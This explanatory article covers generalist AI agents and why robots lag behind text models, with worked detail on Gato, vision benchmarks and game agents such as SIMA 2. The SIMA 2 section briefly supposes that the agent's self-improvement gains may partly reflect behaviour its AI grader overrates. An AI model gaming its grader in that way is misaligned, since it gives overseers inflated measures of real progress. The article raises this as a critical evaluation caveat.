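# Generalist AI agents beyond text, and why physical skill lags behind

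## What a generalist agent is, and what is meant by the physical lag

A generalist agent is a single AI model that acts in many tasks or environments with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. The surroundings may be a video game, a web browser, a software project or a kitchen. Earlier systems mostly handled one setting each, such as chess or welding. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes agents that perceive, reason and act across diverse environments and tasks as a long-standing goal of AI research.

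AI has come much closer to that goal in digital tasks than in physical ones. The physical lag is the fact that generalist models are far less reliable with physical objects than with words, code or mathematics.

The physical lag appears when a robot has to deal with a room, an object or a request that nobody prepared it for. Machines already do a lot of physical work. Five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures that Salvador (2026) cites in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding over about 1,250 hours, or roughly one part every fifty seconds. But it did that one task in one place, behind extra safety barriers.

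### A robot, a cup and a sink

Suppose that somebody tells a humanoid robot, in a kitchen it has never entered, to put a cup in the sink.

At each moment the robot receives an **observation**, the data from its sensors. The controller in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, signals from fingertip touch sensors, and proprioception, meaning the body's readings of its own posture and movement. These inputs don't capture the full condition of the kitchen, which Zhu calls the state. The cup may be half full, or its handle may be hidden behind a toaster. Because observations are partial, the agent also needs its history, the record of what it has observed and done. If the robot has just turned from the sink toward the cup, it can locate the sink only from its history.

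An **action** is what the agent does next. For a language model, it might be a word or a mouse click. For Figure's controller, it is a command to the joints of the entire body, including individual fingers. Putting a cup in a sink takes a long series of these commands, and each one changes the state from which the next must start. If the hand arrives a centimetre off, it may push the cup away, and the robot then has to reach for it in a slightly different place.

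The **policy** is the function that turns observations into actions. Zhu writes it as

π(aₜ | hₜ, g)

which gives the probability that the agent picks action *a* at time *t*, given its history *h* up to that time and the task *g*. A policy that always picks the same action in the same circumstances is a special case, with all the probability on one action. The *g* is what lets one policy serve many purposes. Replace "put the cup in the sink" with "fold the towel" and the weights stay as they are, while the probabilities of the various movements change.

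Once the agent has acted, the world responds. The next state follows from a second probability, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, e), in which *s* is the state and *e* the environment, here this particular kitchen. The robot's sensors deliver a new observation, the history grows by one step, and the policy picks again. To say how well all this is going, Zhu adds a **reward**, a number r(sₜ, aₜ; g) that measures progress on the task. The ideal generalist agent is then the one policy that makes

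E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ; g) ]

as large as possible. The sum adds up the rewards over a whole attempt, and E stands for the average over environments and tasks as well as over chance events. That average separates a generalist from a specialist: a policy that is perfect in one kitchen and helpless in every other scores badly. Zhu's formula takes the reward as given, but choosing one is an engineering problem of its own. For the cup, it might combine success with the time taken, the energy used and safety.

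A **modality** is a kind of input or output, such as spoken or typed instructions, camera images, joint readings, or motor commands. A **token** is one of the discrete units that a model reads or predicts in sequence. In text, it is a word or a piece of a word. Engineers can also cut an image into patches, or round a joint angle to the nearest of a fixed set of values, so that a network built for text can process images and movements in the same way. The model in Figure's *Helix* instead outputs movements as continuous values, and the company argues that action tokens work for simple grippers but become hard to scale on a humanoid's many joints.

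An **embodiment** is the particular body that a model controls, including its sensors, joints and grippers. If a single arm bolted to the counter replaces the humanoid, the kitchen, the cup and the instruction stay the same, but the observations come from different sensors and the actions go to different motors. A policy trained for the humanoid may not have the right number of outputs for the arm. Zhu mostly assumes a fixed body for simplicity, but notes that the full problem needs one more variable, on which the observations, actions, dynamics and policy all depend. Software agents have embodiments in a looser sense, since they work through different interfaces and tools.

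### Where the policy comes from

Nobody writes out a policy of this kind by hand. Training produces it, and four terms describe most of the training.

**Imitation learning** fits the policy to recordings of someone doing the task. A person might steer the robot by remote control through several hundred trips from counter to sink. Training then adjusts the weights until the policy, given each recorded observation, outputs roughly what the person did. The method needs no reward, but it gives little guidance in situations the demonstrator never encountered, such as a cup lying on its side.

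In **reinforcement learning**, the policy learns by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. This can take an enormous number of trials, and in a real kitchen someone would have to put the cup back after each one, so roboticists often use simulation instead. Figure trained one component of Helix 02 in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, varying their properties widely so that the result would carry over to real robots.

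**Pretraining** is a long first stage of training on a large and varied body of data. During this stage, a language model learns to predict the next token of text from the internet. This teaches it much that would help with the cup, such as what sinks are for and where they are usually found.

**Fine-tuning** is a later, usually much shorter stage that adapts the pretrained weights using narrower data. For a robot, that data might be demonstrations of the chores it will do.

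Imitation and reinforcement differ in what the model learns from, while pretraining and fine-tuning differ in when it learns, so a developer can combine them freely. Many language models go through next-token pretraining, then fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning.

### Three kinds of breadth

People who call an AI system "general" may have any of three things in mind.

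One feature of a generalist agent is that it can do a wide range of tasks. A single model, with the same weights, can put away cups, fold towels and make beds, or write contracts and debug software. Zhu counts environments as well as tasks. The distinction is useful for robots because folding a towel in a stranger's house is an old task in a new environment. Researchers call a test "zero-shot" when it involves something absent from training, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing whether that was the house, the towel, the chore or the robot itself.

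Generality can also mean handling many modalities. A model may describe photographs, transcribe speech and write poetry without acting on anything. Finally, generality can mean controlling many kinds of bodies, as when one model controls both a humanoid robot and a countertop robot arm.

An agent can be broad in one way and narrow in others. An assistant on a phone may handle thousands of tasks in text, images and sound but control no body. A humanoid's balance controller draws on several senses and manages dozens of joints, but it does one sort of job on one machine. Breadth is also different from reliability. A robot that attempts a hundred different chores and finishes half of them is broader than the BMW robot but much less dependable. Physical machines have long been reliable at narrow work, but they don't stay reliable when their tasks become more varied. Language models have made considerably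 more progress on this.

### Walking, handling and dexterity

"Physical skill" also covers several abilities, which have advanced at different rates. Two of these are locomotion, which is moving the body from place to place, and manipulation, which is moving or changing objects by contact. The cup task needs both, because the robot has to cross the kitchen and pick up the cup.

Locomotion has improved faster. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes the humanoids of 2015, which fell over constantly. Their successors can breakdance, and much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning in simulation, which replaced hand-written equations for balance and coordination. New electric motors also helped. Sangbae Kim, the MIT engineer who pioneered them, says that robots with conventional motors broke when a policy went wrong in the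 real world, whereas the newer ones have enough give to survive.

Even so, locomotion still needs work. The magazine asked two veterans of the field whether their flagship robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was "totally solved" either. Doors are awkward because they combine locomotion with manipulation. The robot has to turn a handle and pull against a weight while it steps out of the way.

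Dexterity is the part of manipulation that demands precise contact, force or finger control. Pushing a crate across the floor is manipulation but takes little dexterity, while picking up an egg or opening a tight bottle takes a lot. In the sink example, a wet wine glass needs a more careful grip than a sturdy mug with a big handle. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, points out that a robot can avoid much of the difficulty of controlling force by going slowly. Boston Dynamics' Atlas does this when it grasps car parts, though it moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor. A video of a robot completing a delicate task is therefore weaker evidence of dexterity if the robot took ten times as long as a person would.

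Roboticists disagree about which shortage matters most. In *π0.5* (2025), which announces a robot model, the company Physical Intelligence ranks generalization as the biggest challenge, ahead of dexterity. Generalization here means getting even a simple task right in a new setting or with new objects. Agrawal emphasizes force and inertia, and says of robots that are to work like humans, "I think we have to master physics." The two views are compatible in at least some cases, since a robot handling a wet wine glass in an unfamiliar kitchen would face both problems. But the first view calls above all for more varied experience, while the second calls for robots that can sense and regulate how hard they push.

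### The lag in September 2026

Two announcements, nine days apart, show how wide the gap had become. On 8 September, OpenAI reported that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the agents found a "singularity", a case in which the equations blow up, and that the proof passed a formal check in the programming language Lean. The work took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, a report on mathematicians' reactions, notes that within the previous year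 AI systems had already contributed substantially to solving dozens of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

On 17 September, Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, after training on those chores elsewhere. Salvador judges that rate too low for handling everyday chores consistently, and Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

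The comparison is uneven because the two results were scored differently. OpenAI's agents needed only one correct proof, so they could abandon any number of failed attempts, and a computer could check the final one. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours come to at most about a century of agent time, all of it spent on a single problem. Figure's 56% is an average over attempts in real rooms, where a half-made bed counted as a failure. If OpenAI had published the share of its agents' attempts that led anywhere, it might have been well below 56%. Still, the difference in scoring reflects a real difference between the two kinds of work, since an agent can easily discard a failed line of algebra but a robot can't undo breaking a glass.

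Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make computers pass adult reasoning tests than to give them a small child's perception and movement, dates from the 1980s. The lag matters more now because the systems that succeed at reasoning can handle a broad range of tasks, whereas the earlier comparison was with a program that played checkers. Some sceptics now argue that if a model can settle a Millennium problem while robots struggle to make a bed, AI is less general than it looks. Alternatively, physical work may be one domain among many that is merely harder or slower to develop, because recordings of movement are scarce, touch is difficult to sense and mistakes can do damage. If the sceptics are right, the methods that succeeded with text should stall on robots however much data and hardware engineers supply. If physical work is only a harder or slower domain, reliability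 in unfamiliar homes should keep rising as the data and sensors improve. Judging between these explanations requires looking at how today's models work, where they fail and what makes them better.

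## One network for many kinds of data: from Gato to multimodal assistants

In May 2022 a team led by Scott Reed at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, introduced a network called Gato. It could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights. At 1.2 billion weights it was small even for its time, and it did few of these things well. But current assistants and robot controllers still use versions of its method for putting words, pictures and movements into one format.

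### Turning everything into a sequence

Gato is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, so DeepMind had to convert every kind of data into such a sequence.

Text was easy to convert because a standard program could split it into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, each with its own number. Button presses are already whole numbers. For images, DeepMind cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and arranged them in reading order, left to right and top to bottom. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels, for example, becomes sixteen squares. A small extra network then turned the pixels of each square into a vector, a list of numbers, of the same length as the vectors that represent words inside the transformer.

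Joint readings are harder, because they are continuous and their ranges differ enormously. One sensor may vary by thousandths and another by dozens. DeepMind squeezed them with a formula adapted from telephone engineering, where it compresses loud and quiet sounds into a common range:

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(100·|x| + 1) / ln(100·256 + 1)

Here *x* is the reading, |x| its absolute value, sgn(x) its sign, and ln the natural logarithm. Readings between −256 and 256 end up between −1 and 1. DeepMind then divided that interval into 1,024 bins of equal width, numbered from 0, and added 32,000 to each bin number so that it wouldn't overlap with the numbers used for text.

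Suppose a sensor reports that a robot's elbow is turning at 2.5 radians per second. The top of the fraction is ln(251), or 5.525, and the bottom is ln(25,601), or 10.150, so F is 0.544. That is 77.2% of the way from −1 to 1. Since 77.2% of 1,024 is between 790 and 791, the reading falls in bin 790 and becomes token 32,790. Gato can't distinguish speeds between about 2.46 and 2.51, because they all produce this token. Near zero the bins are some 250 times narrower, which keeps small movements distinct. Motor commands in Gato's environments were already between −1 and 1, so Gato binned them without applying the formula.

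Each step in the sequence consists of an observation, then a separator, then an action. Gato's window held 1,024 tokens. In a game with 64-by-64 frames and one button per move, each step would take eighteen tokens, so the window would cover 56 steps, or a few seconds of play.

### What Gato learned to predict

Training minimised this quantity, called the loss:

L = − Σₗ mₗ · ln p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

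The symbol sₗ is the token at position *l*, and *p* is the probability Gato gave it after processing everything before it. A correct motor command adds 0.69 to the loss if Gato gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if Gato gave it 1%. The factor mₗ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for image squares and sensor readings, so Gato used its observations as input but was not trained to predict them.

This makes Gato an imitation learner, trained without rewards or practice. Zhu points out that choosing an action and forecasting its consequences are two predictions from a single joint distribution over actions and future observations. DeepMind trained Gato directly on the first but not the second. World action models, a recent type of robot controller, learn both.

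A model that uses one set of weights for many tasks also needs input that indicates which task to do. The same simulated arm may have to open a drawer or close it, and the first frame can look identical in both cases. DeepMind therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode in which the same agent did the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of the episode, where the finished result was visible. At test time, the researchers began the sequence with a successful demonstration, and Gato continued with that task. In Zhu's notation for a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the demonstration serves as *g*.

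### How well it worked

DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks, of which 596 involved controlling something. Control data made up about 85% of the training mixture. DeepMind recorded most of it from specialist agents, networks that had already mastered a particular game or simulated body, usually through reinforcement learning. Gato showed that one network can learn the skills of hundreds of specialists by copying them, but the specialists had done the hard part of learning how to succeed at each task.

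DeepMind scored Gato on a scale where 0% is the score of random moves and 100% is the expert's score for the task. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. This shows competence across a wide range of tasks, but the threshold is lenient, since half an expert's score could mean dying halfway through a game.

On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 games and more than doubled the human score in 11. DeepMind also trained the same architecture on Atari alone, and that version beat the average human in 44. So at this size, training on many kinds of data reduced Gato's skill considerably. Gato was even weaker at conversation, and answered Marseille when asked for the capital of France.

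In the physical test, Gato controlled a real robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. The blocks had odd shapes, and the sets of shapes in the test were not used in training. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, against 49% for an earlier network built only for this task. Its success rate ranged from 24.5% with the hardest set of shapes to 76.5% with the easiest. Gato was small because a robot controller has to return a new command many times a second, and DeepMind chose the largest network that could keep up.

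### Where training on everything helped

A network that matches specialists on familiar tasks could be doing little more than storing a separate solution to each. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, called it unsurprising that one giant network could do the work of 600 small ones, and focused instead on whether training on a mixture of tasks made new ones easier to learn.

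DeepMind tested this by holding four tasks out of training. For each task, it prepared four versions of a smaller Gato with 364 million weights. One had been trained on all the other data, one only on data from the same domain, and one on images and text but no control data. The fourth started from random weights. DeepMind then fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task.

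The version trained on everything did best in two of the tasks, swinging up a pole on a simulated cart and assembling parts with a simulated arm. The version trained on the same domain came second in both. Neither task involved images. Training on images and text alone did not help with the pole, and it made the assembly results worse than starting from scratch.

The third task was to collect apples in a three-dimensional maze. The same-domain version already came close to the maximum score, so adding the rest of the mixture didn't improve it. Pretraining on images and text did help this time, possibly because the maze looks fairly realistic and the network had learned something relevant from photographs. On the fourth task, Atari boxing, starting from random weights worked better than any pretraining. DeepMind guessed that this was because Atari's graphics resemble nothing else in the data.

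The Batch counted successes on three of the four tasks, which is correct if the baseline is training from scratch. But only two of the tasks benefited from data outside their own domain.

In a further test on the real arm, people spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking blue on green. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the blue-on-green data managed one stack in 200 attempts. Gato's earlier training let it learn the task from far fewer demonstrations, but that training had included many recordings of the same arm stacking red on blue. The result shows transfer between similar tasks, but not whether training on Atari games or captions helped.

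*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey of research on agents with real or simulated bodies, judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework. Gato's developers hoped that scaling it up would fix this.

### What came after

Gato was trained from scratch, and *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) identifies the amount of computation this requires as a bottleneck. By then, other researchers were scaling up by building policies on models already trained on enormous quantities of text and images.

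The Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) is an example of the newer approach. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes how its developers adapted an already trained multimodal language model to robot manipulation, navigation, video games and the control of software interfaces. Imitation alone produced a capable agent that seldom recovered from its own mistakes. *OmniActor* (2025), which surveys this line of work, notes that GEA's training also included reinforcement learning. In a simulated test of finding and picking up objects, GEA succeeded 83% of the time in scenes it had never encountered, beating a policy that had learned with direct access to the simulator's record of where everything was.

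Gato trained mostly on control data, with some language and images mixed in. Its successors learn from language and images first and add control last, as do the vision-language-action models that now run many robots. How much such an agent can do therefore depends heavily on how well the underlying assistant perceives.

### How assistants take in images and sound

The most common design attaches a language model to an encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors describing what the image shows and where. A much smaller network, the projector, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words.

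*GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact example with four billion weights, built at the Chinese carmaker XPeng and several universities. The encoder produces one vector for each image patch. The projector merges the vectors from every two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one, so the language model has a quarter as many to process. The language model takes in these vectors alongside the words of the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

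The researchers first froze the encoder and the language model and used captioned pictures to train only the projector that connects them. They then unfroze everything and trained on a much wider mixture of data. The larger Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the same layout. According to Lockwood, in *Kimi K2.5*, its projector turns merged patches into vectors of 7,168 numbers each, the width of that language model's internal representation.

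GroundingPI also has to output positions, and its solution closely resembles Gato's bins. Its vocabulary includes a thousand extra tokens that stand for the coordinates 0 to 999. In a photograph 1,920 pixels wide, one step is about two pixels. Two of these tokens mark a point and four mark a box.

The alternative is to train on mixed data from the start, as DeepMind did with Gato. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini models this way. Meta's Chameleon (2024) went further by dropping the separate stream for images. It converted images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a single transformer could both read and generate them. With mixed training, images can shape a model's concepts as those concepts form, but training is expensive because the developer can't start from an existing language model.

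A model can combine the two approaches, because training on mixed data from the start affects when it encounters images, while an encoder is part of its architecture. Developers can also reuse a separate encoder. Yu and colleagues took theirs from Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, and attached it to a language model from another company, Alibaba.

Sound is processed in a similar way. Software splits a recording into short frames and measures the energy at each pitch, and an encoder turns the measurements into vectors. In earlier voice assistants, one model transcribed the speech, a language model composed a reply, and a third model read it aloud. Transcription discarded tone of voice and background noise. When OpenAI replaced these three models with a single network in GPT-4o (2024), the average delay before a reply fell from 5.4 seconds to about a third of a second. A five-second delay makes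 conversation awkward and would make it impossible for a model to catch a slipping cup.

### Eye tests for assistants

An assistant can know a great deal about pictures and still see poorly. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. The researchers consulted textbooks for children under twelve and standard tests of visual development, then collected 388 puzzles that need very little language or knowledge. In one, the solver follows a tangled line from a piece of rubbish to the right bin. Others involve spotting the odd one out, counting stacked blocks when some are hidden, or picking the shape that fits a gap.

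Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. The models had particular trouble counting blocks, where none exceeded 20.5% and the adults got every item right. On tracing lines through crossings, Gemini reached 83.3%, but several other models scored zero.

The researchers also gave a short version of the test to eighty children, twenty each at ages three, six, ten and twelve. Most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison with adults on the full test is more reliable. The short version had only twenty questions, so 20 points is four questions, and all the children came from one school.

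Chen and colleagues blame language for the failures. They argue that a person compares two outlines directly, whereas a model first compresses them into something like a description, and a phrase such as "a bump on the left" fits several shapes. Some of the models' written reasoning does read like this. But if language were the whole problem, a model that answers by drawing should do much better. When the same team asked three image generators to draw solutions to 280 of the puzzles, the best scored 18.3% and none completed a maze. Losing detail when the image is first encoded, or losing track of one line among many, would explain both sets of results better than language alone.

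Scores then rose very fast. ProPakistani reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. The best of these is less than four points below the adults. But these models could run Python code, which lets a model enlarge or measure part of a picture, while the January models worked from a plain prompt. According to NVIDIA, K3 achieved its score at maximum reasoning effort. The results show that an assistant with time and tools can now solve nearly all of these puzzles, but they don't measure how much it takes in at a glance, which matters more for a robot in motion.

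Pointing is closer to what a robot needs. Yu and colleagues compared GroundingPI with 44 other models on 34 tests of grounding, which means connecting words to places in an image. Their model averaged 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's much larger general-purpose model, averaged 71.5%. The averages conceal large differences between tests, as these scores from their comparison show:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | GroundingPI | Qwen3-VL-4B |
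|---|---|---|---|
| Point to a control in a screenshot of professional software | 93.2 | 65.8 | 56.7 |
| Point to an object or free spot from a description of its position | 85.9 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| Point to free space around an object | 65.7 | 73.8 | 64.8 |
| Point to every object in a crowded scene | 86.6 | 81.3 | 21.7 |
| Draw boxes around every object in a crowded scene | 65.0 | 74.5 | 14.0 |
| Draw boxes around tiny objects seen from a drone | 37.1 | 40.4 | 31.1 |

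Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, is about as large as GroundingPI, so the performance gap between them in crowded scenes shows how much depends on training.

Astra can score low on boxes even if it finds most of the objects, because the scoring requires the model's box to match the correct one closely. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires a high ratio. If the model's box is 5 pixels too far left, the ratio is 0.90 for a square object 100 pixels wide but only 0.33 for one 10 pixels wide. In the crowded scenes, Astra pointed to objects better than GroundingPI did but drew less accurate boxes around them.

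Several of these tests involve depth, which a flat picture doesn't show directly. Astra's 85.9% on described positions suggests that it can often work out which things are nearer. Its 65.7% on free space is barely above the small Qwen model's score, and this weakness matters because a robot needs to find room to put things down.

The evidence on motion is weaker, because BabyVision's tracking puzzles are still pictures. K3 scores 82.1% on MMVU, a set of expert-level questions about videos, but a model can answer many of them from subject knowledge without following precisely how anything moved.

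For comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. This score and Astra's grounding average measure different things, so the 26-point difference between them has no exact meaning. Still, the model has little room left to improve on one of the most difficult mathematics tests available, but plenty of room to improve at finding things in photographs.

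### What good eyesight adds to action

In software, an agent that locates the right button often only has to click it, so Astra's score of 93.2% on screenshots carries over fairly directly to using a computer. A robot that has located the handle of a cup still has to plan a path for its arm, work out how to close its fingers and choose a suitable grip force, and the picture may not show whether the cup is full or slippery.

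Yu and colleagues measured how much improving a model's vision helps with the rest of a task. They connected each of nine pretrained models to the same type of action module, a network that produces movements. Within each simulated test, they kept the demonstrations and the amount of training fixed, so differences in success should come from the pretrained model.

GroundingPI came first in five of six comparisons, including all four in which the test conditions differed from training. It also needed fewer demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid with dexterous hands, it succeeded in 28.75% of attempts after training on half the demonstrations, while the best competitor reached 27.75% with three quarters of them. This fits the researchers' argument that a robot that can already find the mug can use its scarce demonstrations to learn how to move.

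With all the recordings, however, a model called RynnBrain did slightly better on the humanoid, at 39% against 37.75%. Its developers had trained it more broadly on how objects and places relate to one another. Its successor, RynnBrain 1.1, scored almost zero at drawing boxes in crowded scenes. Exact outlines are evidently not essential for every kind of manipulation.

The success rates are also low in absolute terms. In one test, two simulated arms trained only on demonstrations at tidy tables had to work amid clutter, with different lighting and backgrounds. GroundingPI succeeded 17.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the runner-up, a relative gain of about a quarter. When the researchers included cluttered scenes in the demonstrations, GroundingPI's success rate rose to 66.2%. Part of that rise came from an easier test that also included tidy tables, but varied demonstrations probably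 still helped these arms far more than sharper vision did.

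## Agents that play many video games and act in virtual worlds

Recording varied demonstrations with robot arms is slow and expensive. Video games are a much cheaper source of variety, because thousands already exist and people play nearly all of them by watching a screen and pressing buttons. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes how DeepMind's earlier systems mastered Atari games, Go and StarCraft II. Those systems trained on the same games they would be tested on, with a clear objective such as a high score. Newer agents must play games they have never encountered, and some also follow instructions in ordinary language.

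### A screen, a keyboard and no special access

Many earlier game agents acted through a programming interface, a list of commands such as "craft an axe" written for one game, so each new game needed a new list. *Towards General Computer Control*, which presented an agent for the western game Red Dead Redemption II, proposed a setting in which the agent instead takes in what the screen shows and sends keyboard and mouse operations, as a person does.

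The list of actions can then be very short. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent with three basic commands: move the mouse by a given distance, click a mouse button, and press one or more keys. An agent that uses a gamepad needs sixteen on-off buttons and four numbers for the positions of the two sticks.

A new game changes what appears on the screen and what each action does, but the inputs and outputs keep the same format, so a model can be run in a game it wasn't built for. A robot policy, by contrast, may not fit a new body. The model still has to work out what the buttons do. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZETA* that in Grand Theft Auto V, the same trigger fires a weapon when the character is on foot and accelerates the vehicle when he is driving.

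ByteDance found that with less than 10 billion tokens of training data, raw keys and mouse movements gave worse results in Minecraft than higher-level screen commands did. But raw inputs let recordings from any game fit the same format, so a developer can keep adding data.

### SIMA 2: a multimodal model in the loop

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) as a system that follows simple written instructions in several games. The technical report *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes its successor, a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash-Lite, which is a small, fast multimodal model from Google. The agent receives an instruction and a stream of video frames. It writes text in a fixed format, which may include private reasoning, a reply to the user and a short series of actions. A simple program converts the actions into mouse movements, clicks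 and presses of any of 96 keys.

Most of the training data came from people playing three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. In some sessions one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so that each instruction came before the behaviour it described. Because the recordings contain no written reasoning, the team had a larger Gemini model add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples, which the team calls bridge data. Finally, the team trained the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

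SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games used for training, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. The people had played these games before, but they had to work within the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds, and they did better without them. The six-point gap therefore understates how much better people are at the tasks when time isn't limited.

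The team tested SIMA 2 on two unseen games, using tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and fifty tasks in Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in each game and succeeded at least sometimes in 26 of the Minecraft tasks. The team also recruited experienced gamers who had played neither game. On a subset of the tasks, their first attempts succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft, and the team judges that SIMA 2 is approaching this level. But the team counted only first attempts because people learned a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks, so the comparison leaves out much of what makes people good at new games. SIMA 2's memory is kept short so that it can respond quickly, and the agent needs further training to improve as people did.

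Game training was essential. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, despite considerable effort on the prompts. Knowing what an object is evidently does little to help a model steer a character toward it. The training also weakened some of the model's other abilities. Compared with the original Flash-Lite, scores fell by 15% on a mathematics test, 20% on a science test and 8% on a coding test. The team calls these losses modest, although the 20% drop in science is a noticeable loss for an assistant.

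SIMA 2 can also learn from its own attempts. One copy of Gemini looks at the game and proposes a task that seems achievable, and SIMA 2 tries it. Another copy scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The team trains the agent on the scored attempts. In the game ASKA, SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

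The same grader produced both the training signal and those final scores, so part of the gain could come from behaviour that the grader overrates. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test in which people instructed the improved agent to work through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 did not manage.

The team repeated the exercise in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates an interactive world from a description. Practice in photorealistic city scenes improved the agent's scores on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Nearly all of these tasks involved finding something and walking to it.

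### NitroGen: labels from the corner of the screen

Paying people to play limits how much data a developer can collect. The internet holds vast amounts of gameplay video, but most of it doesn't show which buttons the player pressed. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) found videos that do, because some players display a small picture of a controller in a corner of the video, with each button lighting up as they press it. The practice began with players who compete to finish games quickly.

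The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video and turned the controller pictures into data in three steps. First, software located the picture by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 controller designs. Second, a network read the buttons and stick positions from it. In tests against recorded inputs, the network got 96% of button readings right, but its stick readings were less exact. Third, the researchers discarded stretches in which the player did nothing more than half the time, because a model trained on them learned to do nothing too often. They also covered the controller picture in the corner of the screen, because a model could otherwise learn to copy the player's inputs from it.

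This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The resulting model has 500 million weights and outputs the next sixteen controller states at once from a single frame. It has no language input, no planning and no memory of earlier frames.

NitroGen's test on unseen games is easier than SIMA 2's. The team left one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of data from that game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data. Pretraining raised task completion by an average of 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D role-playing game. With only 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks specific to that game. These gains are relative, so a 52% gain would raise a 40% success rate to about 61%.

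This pattern is consistent with learning by imitation. Dodging and aiming look much alike in many action games, so a model can learn them from any of those games, but it has to learn a rule unique to one game from that game. The comparison does not measure how NitroGen ranks against people, because the baseline was another network. Magne and colleagues note that some test tasks can take human players several hours of repeated attempts.

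### Game-TARS: one action format at scale

ByteDance's Game-TARS combines elements of both approaches. Like SIMA 2, it starts from a model that understands images and text. Its first round of game training used 526 billion tokens, drawn from about 20,000 hours of play, questions about images and other general data. A shorter second round added records of agents writing code, using desktop software and doing research. The two rounds covered more than 500 games.

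Some of the players talked through their decisions as they played. Software transcribed their speech and matched each thought to the action that followed, which taught the model to write reasoning only when it had a decision to make. In Minecraft, the agent succeeded 63% of the time when it reasoned sparingly, 55% with no written reasoning and 45% when it reasoned liberally. In the shooting game Doom, it scored best with no reasoning.

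Game recordings also pose a problem for imitation. A player who walks forward holds down one key, so at more than 90% of time steps the correct action is the same as the one before. A model can predict most of the data by repeating itself and never learn when to turn. ByteDance therefore multiplied each step's contribution to the loss by

ω = (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹

where *k* counts how many steps in a row the action has stayed the same. The first step of a run counts fully, the second counts half and the third a quarter. Twenty steps of walking forward together count for just under two, so the moments at which the player changes course carry much more of the training.

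Game-TARS succeeded in 72% of Minecraft tasks that involved exploring and handling objects, 55% of those that used menus and 66% of combat tasks. An earlier agent trained specifically for Minecraft managed 30 to 33%. Game-TARS had trained extensively on Minecraft, so only the tasks and starting worlds were new to it.

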